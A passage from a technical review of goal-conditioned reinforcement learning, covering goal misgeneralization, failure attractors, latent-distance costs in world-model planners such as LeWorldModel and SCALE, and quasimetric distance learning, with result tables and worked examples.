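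Both results make it easier to train a capable agent from only a goal, but they don't make the goal more complete. The humanoid that fell over at its target had the deepest network that Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues tested.

### The right goal, and an agent that goes elsewhere

An agent can have a correct goal and be able to reach it, yet still pursue something else. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In one experiment, they trained an agent on a platform game that rewarded it for collecting a coin, which was always at the far end of the level. When they then put the coin in random places, the agent still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level. Placing the coin randomly in even a small share of the training levels made this much rarer.

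In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order. During training it could follow an expert that knew the order. When they replaced the expert with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that one too, even though it lost reward.

The rewards in these experiments were correct, but two rules, such as "get the coin" and "go to the end", earned the same reward throughout training, so nothing favoured the intended one. These agents didn't receive a goal state as input. A goal-conditioned policy has some protection, because it can't do well on many different goals if it ignores g. But it can still respond to the wrong part of g. Suppose that in every training photograph with the block in the east room, the lamp is on. The robot might learn to check the lamp instead of the block, and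 the owner would find out only when she took a picture with the block in the east room and the lamp off. To prevent this, she has to anticipate that the robot could rely on the lamp, and vary the lamp and the block separately in training.

An agent may also neglect part of a goal it was trained on. In one test by Zhang and colleagues, the goal was to be at a certain position with zero velocity. The contrastive agent got fairly close to the position but was still moving. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to its training, where position was the most useful feature for telling trajectories apart, so the agent treated velocity as noise.

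A more basic failure can occur even when nothing changes between training and use. In *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL*, Dash (2026) trained small value networks with a goal indicator in grid worlds, mostly 8 by 8, and then turned off all randomness. For a fixed goal, each square then leads to exactly one next square. Because the number of squares is finite, every path must end at the goal, on a square where the agent is stuck, or in a loop. Dash calls these endpoints attractors and calls the squares that lead to an attractor its basin.

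The average success rate in the main setting was 44%, but it ranged from 26% to 67% between training runs that differed only in their random seed. Dash mapped 7,760 combinations of a trained policy and a goal, across five settings:

| Where the paths lead | Share of maps | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly to the goal | 17.4% | 94% |
| Mostly to one other attractor | 54.1% | 7% |
| To several attractors | 24.5% | 24% |
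| Contested or partly to the goal | 4.0% | 55% |

Nearby goals could have very different maps. One policy reached the goal at square (3, 4) from everywhere, but when the goal was (4, 3), most paths ended at another attractor.

In the house, such an attractor might be a loop in which the robot slides the block back and forth near the door. This looks like the shuttling under the hand-written reward R̃, but here the robot gets no reward for it and shuttles only because its value estimates are slightly wrong. An attractor isn't a rival aim like the end of the level was for the game-playing agent, and an occasional random action might be enough to break the loop.

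Dash also found a warning sign that takes little compute to check, a low share of squares next to the goal from which the agent steps into it. If the share is zero, the agent can't reach the goal from anywhere. In the main setting, treating a share of one half or less as a warning caught 93% of the goals that the agent reached from fewer than a quarter of the squares, and 92% of the warnings were correct. A high share doesn't guarantee success, because an agent that starts further away may never get near the goal.

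These policies trained for only 500 episodes, and Dash didn't test whether relabelling or longer training removes the attractors, so the percentages are weak evidence about better-trained agents. The method also needs a world small enough to check every state. In a larger world, a designer can still test goals one at a time to find failures that an average success rate would hide. These tests will reveal an attractor under the training conditions, but they will reveal an agent that watches the lamp only if one of the test photographs breaks the link between the lamp and the block.

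## Distances in the latent space of an image encoder

Relabeling an attempt or counting how often an agent fails requires a way to tell whether the agent reached the goal. This is easy to check in a grid world, but a robot with a camera often has to rely on the distance between the latent representations of its current image and the goal image. That distance is also a proxy reward, although nobody chose its terms.

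### Distances from reconstruction

Nair and colleagues used the reward −‖e(s) − e(g)‖, which is minus the straight-line distance in latent space. To train the variational autoencoder that supplies the encoder e, they let the agent act at random, collected the images and maximised

E[log p(s | z)] − β · D(q(z | s) ‖ p(z)).

For each image s, the encoder outputs a Gaussian distribution over vectors, q(z | s), with mean e(s). The first term is high when the decoder p(s | z) can rebuild the image from a vector drawn from this distribution. The second term, weighted by β, uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence D to keep q(z | s) close to a standard Gaussian p(z).

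As a result, a random draw from a Gaussian is likely to resemble the vector of some real scene, so the agent can invent goals and practise reaching them. For relabelling, Nair and colleagues drew half of the goals from the Gaussian and half from later in the same trajectory. Invented goals don't need images, because the policy, the value function and the reward all work on vectors.

As the policy improves, it reaches places that the random data didn't cover, where the encoder's output may be arbitrary. The researchers therefore kept training the encoder as the agent learned, so the reward for a given pair of images changed during training. They also tried weighting the latent dimensions by the encoder's certainty, which gives the reward a probabilistic interpretation, but unweighted distance worked better.

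Reconstruction favours whatever changes many pixels. Suppose the lamp in the house is on in half of the images and brightens all 10,000 pixels by 0.2. A decoder with no information about the lamp does best by painting the average, so every pixel is off by 0.1 and the total squared error is 100. A decoder with no information about the block paints bare floor, so 100 pixels are off by 0.5 and the error is 25. An encoder that has to leave something out therefore gains four times as much by recording the lamp. (Nair and colleagues measure the error by cross-entropy, which gives a similar imbalance.)

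### A planner that searches in latent space

Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, do without a decoder. They train on recorded images and actions, with no rewards, and use two networks:

z_t = enc(o_t) and ẑ_{t+1} = pred(z_t, a_t).

The encoder turns the image o_t into a vector of 192 numbers, and the predictor estimates the next vector from this one, the action and a few earlier frames. Both learn by minimising ‖ẑ_{t+1} − z_{t+1}‖², the squared error of the prediction.

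This loss has a useless solution, known as collapse. If the encoder gives every image the same vector, the predictor is never wrong, but every state is then at distance 0 from every goal. To prevent this, Maes and colleagues add a term called SIGReg. In each training step, it

1. picks 1,024 random directions in the latent space;
2. projects the vectors of the current batch onto each direction, which gives one number per image;
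3. uses a statistical test to measure how far those numbers are from a standard Gaussian;
4. averages the result over all directions and adds it to the loss with a weight of 0.1.

A collapsed encoder gets a high penalty because its projections all fall on one point. If the projection onto every direction is Gaussian, so is the whole distribution, by a theorem of Cramér and Wold. The number of directions hardly affects the results, so the penalty's weight is the only setting in the loss that needs tuning, whereas the closest earlier method has six.

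The model has no policy and no value function. Given a goal photograph, it searches for actions by the cross-entropy method. With the published settings, the search works as follows:

1. Encode the current camera image as z₁ and the goal photograph as z_g.
2. Draw 300 random action sequences.
3. Run the predictor along each sequence to get the predicted final vector ẑ_H.
4. Score each sequence by ‖ẑ_H − z_g‖², where lower is better.
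5. Keep the 30 best, draw 300 new sequences that resemble them, and repeat for 30 rounds.
6. Carry out the best plan, or the first part of it, then take a new picture and start again.

A plan is scored only on its predicted final state. Breaking the vase lowers the score only if the broken vase moves ẑ_H away from the photograph's vector. When the goal was an exact match with the whole final state, breaking the vase reduced the value of a plan to 0. Here the penalty depends on how the encoder represents the broken vase, and nobody chooses how large it is.

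The plan covers 25 environment steps because errors build up when the predictor runs on its own output. If the goal is further away, the planner can only choose the plan that ends nearest to it. This works as long as latent distance keeps falling as the robot makes progress.

The model has only 15 million parameters and trains on one graphics processor in a few hours. Maes and colleagues tested it on four simulated tasks: pushing a T-shaped block to a given position and angle (Push-T), moving a cube with a robot arm, reaching with a two-jointed arm, and moving between two rooms. On Push-T, its success rate was 18% higher than that of the earlier method with six settings.

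### Features learned elsewhere

Another way to avoid collapse is to use a pretrained encoder and keep it frozen. *DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses DINOv2, a general-purpose image encoder trained on a large collection of images, and trains only the predictor on the robot's data. The search is the same as before and again minimizes the squared distance between the predicted final state and the goal.

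They argue that seeing is a general skill, so learning it from scratch in each new environment is inefficient. They also doubt that features learned by reconstructing images contain enough information about the task. When they trained their predictor partly on a reconstruction loss, it performed worse.

Planning with DINO-WM is slow because it represents each image with about 200 vectors, one for each patch, whereas LeWorldModel uses a single vector. In *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models*, Hu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that a plan on the cube task took 91 seconds with DINO-WM and 1.2 seconds with LeWorldModel.

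Distances in LeWorldModel depend on what helps prediction in the recorded data, while those in DINO-WM depend on images unrelated to the house. Apart from the goal photograph, neither system uses any information about what the owner cares about.

### When the distance stops rising

Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, examined how LeWorldModel's distance behaves far from the goal. Singh used TwoRoom, a flat world in which an agent moves between two rooms through a door in the dividing wall. A copy of the model that Singh had already trained there reached 94% of goals 25 steps away in the recorded data, but only 26% of goals 100 steps away.

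The predictor is probably not at fault, although its errors build up over long predictions. Singh ran it forward on recorded actions and compared its error with that of assuming that nothing moves. The predictor's error was 9% as large after 25 steps and 19% as large after 75. The planner looks only 25 steps ahead, so it doesn't use the longer predictions that might fail.

Singh then drew the agent at many known positions, encoded the pictures and compared the distances between 7,140 pairs:

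| True distance | 0–20 | 20–40 | 40–60 | 60–80 | 80–100 | 100–120 | 120–150 | 150–300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean latent distance | 15.9 | 18.5 | 19.7 | 20.0 | 20.6 | 20.7 | 20.6 | 19.9 |

Latent distance rises mostly over the first 40 units of actual distance, hardly changes beyond about 80, and falls slightly beyond about 120. When the goal is 150 units away, all the plans that the search compares end far from it, so their scores are nearly the same whether or not they approach it. The fall in latent distance is only about 4% from the peak to the last distance band, but because the scores otherwise differ so little, it can make plans that move away from the goal score better. Of the 37 failed attempts at distant goals, 26 ended further from the goal than they began.

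Singh doesn't explain why the distance levels off, but *Beyond a Single Latent Space* (Zhao, Yue and colleagues, 2026) gives a likely reason. In a space with many dimensions, the distances between unrelated points are all close to the same value. For two random points from a standard Gaussian with 192 dimensions, that value is √(2 · 192) ≈ 19.6, and the distance has a standard deviation of about 1. SIGReg pushes the vectors towards this Gaussian, and 19.6 is close to the level at which Singh's distances stop rising.

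Singh also measured two other copies of the model, and their distances didn't level off in this way. One used only about 19 effective dimensions, compared with 68 for the copy in the table. This fits the explanation, since distances vary more in fewer dimensions, but the copies also differed in how much history the predictor received and how their training data encoded actions.

The original authors' published weights show the same levelling off. Across all four sets of weights, success at distant goals followed the order of how well latent distance ranked true distance:

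| Weights | Error one step ahead | Rank correlation of distances | Success at 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh, second early run | 0.829 | 0.87 | 80% |
| Singh, first early run | not given | 0.85 | 66% |
| Singh, main copy | 0.116 | 0.45 | 26% |
| Original authors | 0.410 | 0.42 | 14% |

Singh also claims that the less accurately a model predicted, the more often it succeeded, but the table doesn't support this. The main copy both predicts and plans better than the original authors' weights.

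### Changing only the planner's cost

The latent vectors contained the agent's position, but the distances between them reflected it poorly. Singh used 350 pictures to fit a linear map from latent vectors to coordinates and tested it on another 150. The map predicted the coordinates with an R² of 0.992 and an average error of 1.7 units.

Singh therefore replaced the cost and left both networks unchanged. One replacement was the distance between the position coordinates that the linear map decodes from the predicted state and from the goal. The other was a small network trained without position labels to estimate how many steps apart two recorded frames were.

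| Planner's cost (goals 100 steps away) | Singh's main copy | Original authors' weights |
|---|---|---|
| Latent distance | 26% | 14% |
| Distance between decoded positions | 88% | 70% |
| Learned number of steps | 98% | 34% |

With the learned cost, the agent also reached 98% of goals 25 steps away. When Singh cut the time limit for distant goals from 150 steps to 50, the agent reached 92% of them with the learned cost and 20% with latent distance. This is possible because the recorded agent wandered, so a goal 100 steps away in the data may have a much shorter route.

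On Singh's copy, the learned cost beat decoded position although it was a worse estimate of straight-line distance. Singh attributes this to the wall. For pairs of positions equally far apart in a straight line, the learned cost was on average 24% higher when the wall lay between them. Latent distance was 4% lower in those cases, and the distance between decoded positions does not depend on the wall. In the house, this is the difference between a block 0.8 metres from the mark and a block 20 steps from it. The explanation is plausible, but the gap between 88% and 98% is only 5 episodes out of 50.

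The order reversed on the original authors' weights. Singh had trained the learned cost on real frames, but the planner applies it to predicted ones, and the predictor in these weights is less accurate than the one in Singh's own copy. The cost's average error was 10 steps on real frames and 18 on predicted ones. Singh then trained it on both kinds, which reduced the error on predicted frames to 8 steps. The 34% in the table was measured after this correction. The learned cost that reached 98% on Singh's own copy had a larger average error, 13 steps, so average error can't fully explain the lower result. The planner may be finding unusual action sequences for which the learned cost is far too low, which an average over recorded actions wouldn't reveal.

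The evidence comes from one simple environment, with one training run per set of weights and 50 episodes per test. Singh is an independent researcher and the sole author. Using decoded position also requires pictures with known coordinates, which are easy to make in a simulator but harder to get in a house.

Zhao and colleagues, working separately from Singh, tested LeWorldModel on 600 episodes per distance. Its success rate in TwoRoom fell from 61.5% for goals 50 steps away to 27% for goals 100 steps away. On Push-T it fell from 56% to 20%, but on the cube task it didn't fall (51% and 54%). So the failure at long range isn't limited to Singh's copy, but it doesn't appear in every task.

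Their remedy is to add a second latent space, whose encoder and predictor learn from states many steps apart. The planner uses them to choose a series of subgoals, then switches to the first latent space for the last stretch, because states that match in the second space can still differ in details that matter. This method's success rate in TwoRoom at 100 steps was 92.5%. The method also changes how the predictors train, so the second space may not be the only reason for this result.

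### Why readable information may not count

Hu and colleagues give a general account of how a latent space can contain the state while its distances hardly reflect it. They rotate the space so that its axes are the principal directions, along which the coordinates c₁, c₂, … are uncorrelated and have variances λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ …. The squared distance between two vectors is then the sum of (c_j − c_j′)² over all directions. The metric leverage of direction j is its average contribution for two independently drawn images, which is

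E[(c_j − c_j′)²] = 2λ_j,

because the variances of two independent draws add up.

Suppose an encoder represents the house with two numbers. The first is 8 if the lamp is on and 0 if it is off, and each is equally likely. The second is the block's position in metres along a 6-metre line, with every position equally likely. The lamp's variance is 16 and the block's is 3, so their leverages are 32 and 6, and the lamp accounts for 84% of the average squared distance. In the goal photograph, the lamp is off. A plan that delivers the block but accidentally turns on the lamp ends at a squared distance of 8² = 64 from the goal. A plan that keeps the lamp off but leaves the block 6 metres away ends at 6² = 36. A planner that minimizes this distance therefore leaves the block where it is, even though the second number gives the block's exact position.

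Hu and colleagues prove that this gap can be as wide as one likes. For any state of d_q numbers and any larger latent space of d_z dimensions, they construct a case in which a linear decoder recovers the state perfectly, but squared latent distance has almost no correlation with squared distance between states. They store the state in d_q coordinates after multiplying it by a small factor α, and fill the other coordinates with independent Gaussian noise of variance 1. A decoder only has to divide by α, but the correlation is

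ρ = 1 / √(1 + (d_z − d_q) / (α⁴ · d_q)).

With 192 dimensions, a state of two numbers and α = 1/2, this gives 0.026. Setting α = 1, which corresponds to the perfectly even Gaussian that SIGReg is designed to produce, raises it only to 0.10. Real encoders should do better, because their other coordinates describe the same scene and aren't pure noise.

### Training the distance to match the state

The remedy of Hu and colleagues, called SCALE, adds a third term to LeWorldModel's loss:

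λ_corr · [1 − ρ(x, y)].

Here x is a list of squared latent distances between pairs of frames, y is the list of squared distances between the corresponding states, and ρ is their correlation. The simulator supplies the states, and each state variable is divided by its standard deviation before the distances are computed. Each training step draws 4,096 pairs. In half of them, both frames come from the same short clip, and in the other half they come from different episodes. The planner still uses only images and takes no longer than before.

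The next table gives the rank correlation between latent and state distance on new frames, followed by the planning success rate. The success rate is an average over five search sizes, and the search uses an improved version of the cross-entropy method. In PointMaze, a ball moves through a maze.

| Task | Correlation: LeWorldModel | with SCALE | DINO-WM | Success: LeWorldModel | with SCALE | DINO-WM |
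|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 63.9% | 68.3% | 51.7% |
| Two-jointed arm | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 78.8% | 81.4% | 73.3% |
| Cube | 0.00 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 64.3% | 70.8% | 62.5% |
| TwoRoom | 0.41 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 82.5% | 92.7% | 98.2% |
| PointMaze | 0.52 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 80.9% | 83.4% | 90.4% |

SCALE improved the success rate on all five tasks by 2.5 to 10.2 percentage points. With the standard search, the gains ranged from 0.3 points for the two-jointed arm to 11.7 for TwoRoom.

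As a control, the researchers trained LeWorldModel with an extra network that predicted the state from the latent vector. This made the state easy to decode but left the correlations almost unchanged. The control did worse than SCALE on four of the five tasks, which supports the idea that the distances in the latent space matter, not just the information it contains. On Push-T, however, the control did slightly better than SCALE (69.1%), with a correlation of only 0.18.

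Correlation is also a poor guide to which system plans better. DINO-WM has a far higher correlation than LeWorldModel on Push-T but succeeds less often, probably because its predictions there are much less accurate. Hu and colleagues prove a bound on how far the chosen plan can be from the best one, with one term for imperfect correlation and one for prediction error. The bound guarantees little in practice, because even with perfect predictions, the correlation across 300 candidate plans would have to exceed 0.999 to guarantee that the chosen plan is within one standard deviation of the best.

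Too high a weight on correlation can lower success. In a single training run on PointMaze, a weight λ_corr of 0.03 raised success from 80% to 92%, while a weight of 1 lowered it to 75%. The state in PointMaze is the ball's position, so SCALE trains the latent distance to match straight-line distance, even through the maze's walls. This may explain the drop, although a higher weight kept helping in TwoRoom, which also has a wall.

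### Near the goal and far from it

In *Spoofing the Latent State*, Bhosikar, Meng and colleagues (2026) dispute what the low correlation on Push-T means. Their paper is mainly about misleading the planner with altered goal images, but they first measured how LeWorldModel's distance responds to each object in the scene and found that the T-shaped block affects it strongly. Moving the block by one pixel shifts the latent vector about three times as far as moving the agent by one pixel. Copying only the block's position and angle from one scene into another reproduced 99% of the average squared distance between the two.

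The overall correlation is low because the distance levels off, as it does in TwoRoom. Moving the block 16 pixels produces 59% of the typical distance between unrelated scenes, and moving it 32 pixels produces 88%. That typical distance is 19.7, again about the distance expected between two samples from a 192-dimensional standard Gaussian. Over all pairs of scenes, Bhosikar and colleagues find a rank correlation of 0.16, close to the 0.13 that Hu and colleagues report. The correlation is 0.41 for the closest 5% of pairs, 0.57 for the closest 0.1%, and 0.11 for the rest. Restricting the range usually weakens a correlation, so the higher values at short range are good evidence that the distance is informative there.

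Metric leverage doesn't capture this because it averages over randomly chosen pairs, most of which are far apart. Hu and colleagues tested only goals 25 steps away, where the original distance is often good enough. This may explain why SCALE gained so little on Push-T after raising the correlation from 0.13 to 0.77. Results from Singh and from Zhao and colleagues suggest that a better distance measure matters more for distant goals.

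In the cube task with goals 25 steps ahead, the cube was already within the goal tolerance at the start of 183 of the 250 episodes that Bhosikar and colleagues sampled. High success in this setting is therefore weak evidence that the distance can guide the arm to move anything.

### Choosing what counts

SCALE requires someone to choose which variables make up the state, a choice that using a photograph as the goal seemed to remove. Hu and colleagues chose them by hand, leaving out velocities and redundant variables. For Push-T, they used the agent's position and the block's position and angle. Using the full simulator state instead made little difference to success, but these benchmarks measure only success at the task and include nothing like a vase that the agent could break along the way.

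If the designer of the house robot supplies only the block's coordinates, training makes the latent distance track the block's position and depend less on everything else. The vase is still in the goal photograph, but breaking it adds little to the distance the planner minimizes.

She could add the vase as a variable that is 1 when it is broken and 0 otherwise. Dividing by the standard deviation then gives this variable a weight that she didn't choose and that depends on how often the vase was broken in the recordings. If the vase is broken in 1% of the recorded frames, the standard deviation is about 0.1, and breaking it adds about 100 to the squared state distance. Sliding the block from one end of the house to the other adds 12, if all positions along the way are equally common. But if the vase is broken in half of the frames, breaking it adds only 4, which is less than sliding the block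 does.

Hu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *SWIM*, try to learn the weights. They train a network to work out which action the robot took from the current state and the change in state that followed. Each variable's change first passes through a gate g_k between 0 and 1, and a penalty on the gates pushes them towards zero unless the variable helps. SCALE then uses the weighted distance

Σ_k g_k · (q_k − q_k′)²,

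where q and q′ are the two states. On five simulated manipulation tasks, this raised success by about 1 percentage point on average over equal weights. The gain was between 1.0 and 6.0 points depending on the task, when the researchers used the standard search and picked the best penalty for each task.

The method can detect variables unrelated to the scene. When Hu and colleagues added 26 variables from unrelated recordings to the cube task, none received a gate above 0.31. With equal weights, the extra variables lowered success from 75.5% to 74.2%. A weighted version reached 75.2%, though these figures come from a single training run.

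The designer still chooses the list of variables, the recordings and the strength of the penalty. The gates also measure how much each variable helps to identify the robot's actions, which isn't the same as how much it matters to the owner. On the cube task, with one of the paper's default penalties, only five variables kept a gate of at least 0.5: the heights of the gripper and the cube, and three features of the arm's joint angles. The cube's horizontal position wasn't among them, although the task is to put the cube in the right place. A vase that stays untouched in every recording doesn't help to identify the robot's actions, so its gate would shrink towards zero, even if it stays untouched because the owner wants it that way.

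## Distances learned from the number of steps between states

A recorded trajectory shows how many steps the robot took from any of its states to any later one, regardless of how similar the two camera images are. The cost function that fixed LeWorldModel's planner in TwoRoom was learned from such counts. Counting steps requires no labels or hand-written distance, but the robot may have taken more steps than it needed to.

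### Telling future states from random ones

The contrastive method of Eysenbach and colleagues trains a network to judge whether a state came later in the same trajectory. One encoder, φ, takes a state and an action, and another, ψ, takes a possible future state. The score of a pair is the inner product f(s, a, g) = φ(s, a)ᵀψ(g). For each recorded state and action, training

1. starts a clock that has a chance of 1 − γ of stopping at each step, and takes the state the trajectory is in when it stops as the positive example, s⁺;
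2. takes a future state from a random point in the data, usually in another trajectory, as the negative example, s⁻;
3. adjusts the encoders to increase log σ(f(s, a, s⁺)) + log(1 − σ(f(s, a, s⁻))).

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns the score into a probability that the pair is positive. Let P(g | s, a) be how often g turns up as the positive example after action a in state s, and p(g) how often it turns up as a negative one. The best possible classifier calls the pair positive with probability P(g | s, a) / (P(g | s, a) + p(g)). Setting this equal to σ(f) gives

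f*(s, a, g) = log [P(g | s, a) / p(g)].

The optimal score therefore measures how much more likely the goal becomes after the action. Suppose the block is on the mark in 1% of random future states, but in 4% of those after a slide north near the door and 0.5% of those after a slide south. The scores are ln 4 ≈ 1.39 and ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69, so the robot slides the block north. The factor p(g) is the same for both actions, so it doesn't affect the choice. Under the staying objective, the value of the action is p(g | s, a), so the score can guide the policy without a reward function.

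This value depends on the behaviour that produced the data. Suppose half of the recorded trips from the wall to the mark took 20 steps and the other half took 100 because the robot was wandering or had another goal. With γ = 0.99, the average value is (0.818 + 0.366)/2 = 0.592, which corresponds to a distance of 52 steps, although the shortest route takes only 20.

An agent that can collect more data improves its estimate by acting on the scores and training again. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that each round approximately improves the policy, provided the agent discards some training examples, though in their tests discarding them could make the results worse. An agent with a fixed set of recordings gets only one round. If one recording shows the block moving from the west room to the door and another shows it moving from the door to the mark, no positive pair links the west room to the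 mark, so the score for the whole trip stays low.

### The ledge and the triangle inequality

The shortest distance has a property that can join those two recordings. Let d(s, g) be the lowest expected number of steps from s to g. One way to get to g is to go to some state w by the best route and then to g by the best route, which takes d(s, w) + d(w, g) steps on average. The best way to g can't be slower than this one, so

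d(s, g) ≤ d(s, w) + d(w, g).

This is the triangle inequality. A quasimetric is a function that satisfies it, is never negative and gives every state a distance of 0 to itself. An ordinary metric must also be symmetric, so that d(s, g) = d(g, s). Wang, Torralba and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning*, also prove the converse, that every quasimetric is the optimal cost of reaching goals in some environment. Any stricter requirement, such as symmetry, would therefore rule out some environments.

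Suppose the owner builds a ramp beside the ledge, so that the block takes 1 step to go down and 9 to come back. A symmetric distance must assign both trips the same number x. The two errors, |x − 1| and |9 − x|, add up to at least 8, so one of them is at least 4. With x = 5, the lower floor appears to be 5 steps from the mark, so the planner pushes the block over the ledge rather than ending with it in a part of the house 7 steps from the mark, even though the true distance from the lower floor is 9.

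A network can satisfy the triangle inequality by design. One such design encodes each state as a vector and computes

d(x, y) = max over m of max(0, x_m − y_m).

If the upper floor has the vector (1, 0) and the lower floor has (0, 9), the distance going down is max(1, 0) = 1 and the distance coming up is max(0, 9) = 9. The triangle inequality holds because each coordinate satisfies it and taking the maximum preserves it. Larger versions average this maximum over several groups of coordinates.

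### Pushing states apart

Quasimetric reinforcement learning, the method of Wang and colleagues, uses such a network and solves a constrained optimisation problem:

maximise the average of d(s, g) over random pairs of states,
subject to d(s, s′) ≤ 1 for every recorded step from s to s′.

If the recordings contain a path of n steps from s to g, the constraints and the triangle inequality imply d(s, g) ≤ n. The shortest such path sets the tightest limit. The true shortest distance meets every constraint and reaches the tightest limit for every pair of states at once, so it is the solution. Wang and colleagues compare this to pulling apart two objects joined by several chains, where the shortest chain limits how far apart they can get.

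In practice, the method enforces the constraint only on average, through a multiplier that rises when the network overestimates single steps. The argument also assumes that the recordings cover the environment well and that each action has one outcome. In a test where a car must build up speed to climb a hill, all the data came from random actions. The method recovered the shortest distances accurately, while the contrastive score only roughly estimated how long the random behaviour took. A symmetric version of the method also failed, because gravity makes going up and coming down very different.

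The OGBench tasks make it possible to test whether a method can join trajectories, because each maze comes with two kinds of data. In one, an imperfect expert travels to goals all over the maze. In the other, called "stitch", the trajectories are short, so no single one connects a start to a distant goal. Kang, Kim and Oh (2026), in *Latent Representation Alignment for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, list these success rates, each averaged over five goals and eight training runs:

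| Success rate (%) | Contrastive, long recordings | Contrastive, short recordings | Quasimetric RL, long recordings | Quasimetric RL, short recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving point, medium maze | 29 | 0 | 82 | 80 |
| Moving point, large maze | 39 | 0 | 86 | 84 |
| Moving point, giant maze | 27 | 0 | 68 | 50 |
| Four-legged ant, medium maze | 95 | 53 | 88 | 59 |
| Four-legged ant, large maze | 83 | 11 | 75 | 18 |
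| Four-legged ant, giant maze | 16 | 0 | 14 | 0 |

For the moving point, the quasimetric works as the theory predicts, while the contrastive method fails completely once the recordings are short. The triangle inequality helps much less for the ant, probably because the ant's state has 29 numbers, including its joint angles and velocities, so two recordings almost never pass through exactly the same state. The network has to join recordings at states that are close but not identical, and the triangle inequality doesn't determine which states are close enough.

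### Random outcomes

Quasimetric reinforcement learning has a more basic problem when actions have random outcomes. In the earlier example without the ramp, the robot can choose a gentle push, which gets the block to the mark 40% of the time, or a hard push, which gets it there 30% of the time but otherwise sends it over the ledge. After a failed gentle push, the robot can try again. The recordings contain successful pushes of both kinds, so the constraint limits the distance to the mark to at most 1 step. The best policy, repeating the gentle push, takes 2.5 steps on average, and a robot that relied on the hard push would usually never get the block to the mark.

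Myers and colleagues proposed a distance in 2024 that remains a quasimetric in random worlds. For a policy π, let P_π(g | s) be the discounted probability of being at g after starting from s. Their successor distance is

d(s, g) = min over π of ln [P_π(g | g) / P_π(g | s)].

The numerator corrects for the fact that an agent may not be able to stay at its goal. For the policy that delivers the block in 20 steps and pushes it over the ledge on the next one, with γ = 0.99, P(g | s) is 0.0082 and P(g | g) is only 0.01. If the distance were −ln P(g | s), converted into steps, the start would be 478 steps from the mark and the mark would be 458 steps from itself. The numerator subtracts the 458 from the 478, which gives the correct distance of 20 steps.

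The ratio P_π(g | s) / P_π(g | g) equals the arriving value, E[γᵀ], because an agent that is at g when the clock stops must first have reached g in time. P_π(g | s) is therefore the arriving value times P_π(g | g), which the division cancels. The arriving value for a route through a waypoint is the product of the arriving values for its two legs. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, so the triangle inequality holds even when outcomes are random. Contrastive training already estimates the probabilities in the ratio, so computing the distance takes only a change of variables.

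But contrastive training estimates them for the recorded behaviour, without the minimum over policies. If the recordings contain equal numbers of gentle and hard pushes, the block's distance from the mark comes out at about 70 steps, because the hard pushes so often end on the lower floor. Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Quasimetric Representations*, set out to repair this with Temporal Metric Distillation. It starts from the contrastive estimate, in a quasimetric network that also represents pairs of a state and an action, and adds two constraints:

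- d(s, (s, a)) = 0 for every action a, because choosing an action takes no time.
- e^(−d((s, a), g)) = γ · E[e^(−d(s′, g))], where the average is over the states s′ that the action may lead to.

By the triangle inequality, d(s, g) ≤ d(s, (s, a)) + d((s, a), g). The first constraint sets d(s, (s, a)) to zero, so a state can be no further from the goal than that state paired with its best action. This replaces the maximum over actions in ordinary value learning. The second constraint accounts for failures as well as successes, so a push that succeeds by luck isn't treated as reliable. It gives 0.99 · 0.3 = 0.297 for the hard push, or about 121 steps, and 2.5 steps for the gentle push. Myers and colleagues prove that the procedure converges to the optimal successor distance if the data cover every state and action.

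### Longer steps for long tasks

The second constraint passes information back one step at a time, and small errors can build up over a trip of thousands of steps. Zheng, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Multistep Quasimetric Learning for Scalable Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, let the information travel further. They pick a waypoint w that the recording reached k steps later, on the way to the goal, and train towards

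e^(−d((s, a), g)) = γᵏ · e^(−d(w, g)).

The method keeps the zero cost of choosing an action but drops the contrastive loss. In most tests, k was 1 in a fifth of the examples and was drawn at random in the rest, with short gaps most likely. The drawback is that the route from s to w is the one the robot took, including any detours. The theorem guarantees only that the new policy is at least as good as the recorded behaviour, and it again requires data on every state and action.

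Their OGBench results show how much the longer steps matter. The last row uses camera images, and the others use the simulator's state:

| Success rate (%) | Quasimetric RL | Successor distance | Temporal Metric Distillation | Multistep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, giant maze, short recordings | 49.7 | 8.1 | 9.1 | 59.2 |
| Ant, giant maze, short recordings | 0.4 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 35.1 |
| Humanoid, giant maze, long recordings | 0.4 | 5.0 | 9.2 | 46.5 |
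| Scene with drawer, window and locks | 5.4 | 1.2 | 21.9 | 76.8 |
| Ant, giant maze, short recordings, images | 0.0 | 22.3 | 14.5 | 26.9 |

Temporal Metric Distillation does much better than the successor distance in the scene task, but only slightly better in the first three mazes, and worse with images. Its guarantee of finding the optimal distance evidently doesn't hold with limited data and a real network. For the moving point, which has simple dynamics, the older quasimetric method does far better than either.

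Three different tasks have identical published scores for the contrastive method, quasimetric reinforcement learning and the successor distance. This is probably a copying error, so the table above omits those tasks. Zheng and colleagues claim a tenfold improvement on one of them, the humanoid's giant maze with short recordings, but their figures are 26.5% for the multistep method and 6.3% for Temporal Metric Distillation, a factor of about four. In the same maze, the multistep method scored 0% when they fixed k at 1.

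The method is weaker when the arm has to manipulate objects from camera images. On one task with two cubes, it scored 26%, compared with 59% for HIQL, an older method in which one policy picks subgoals and another reaches them.

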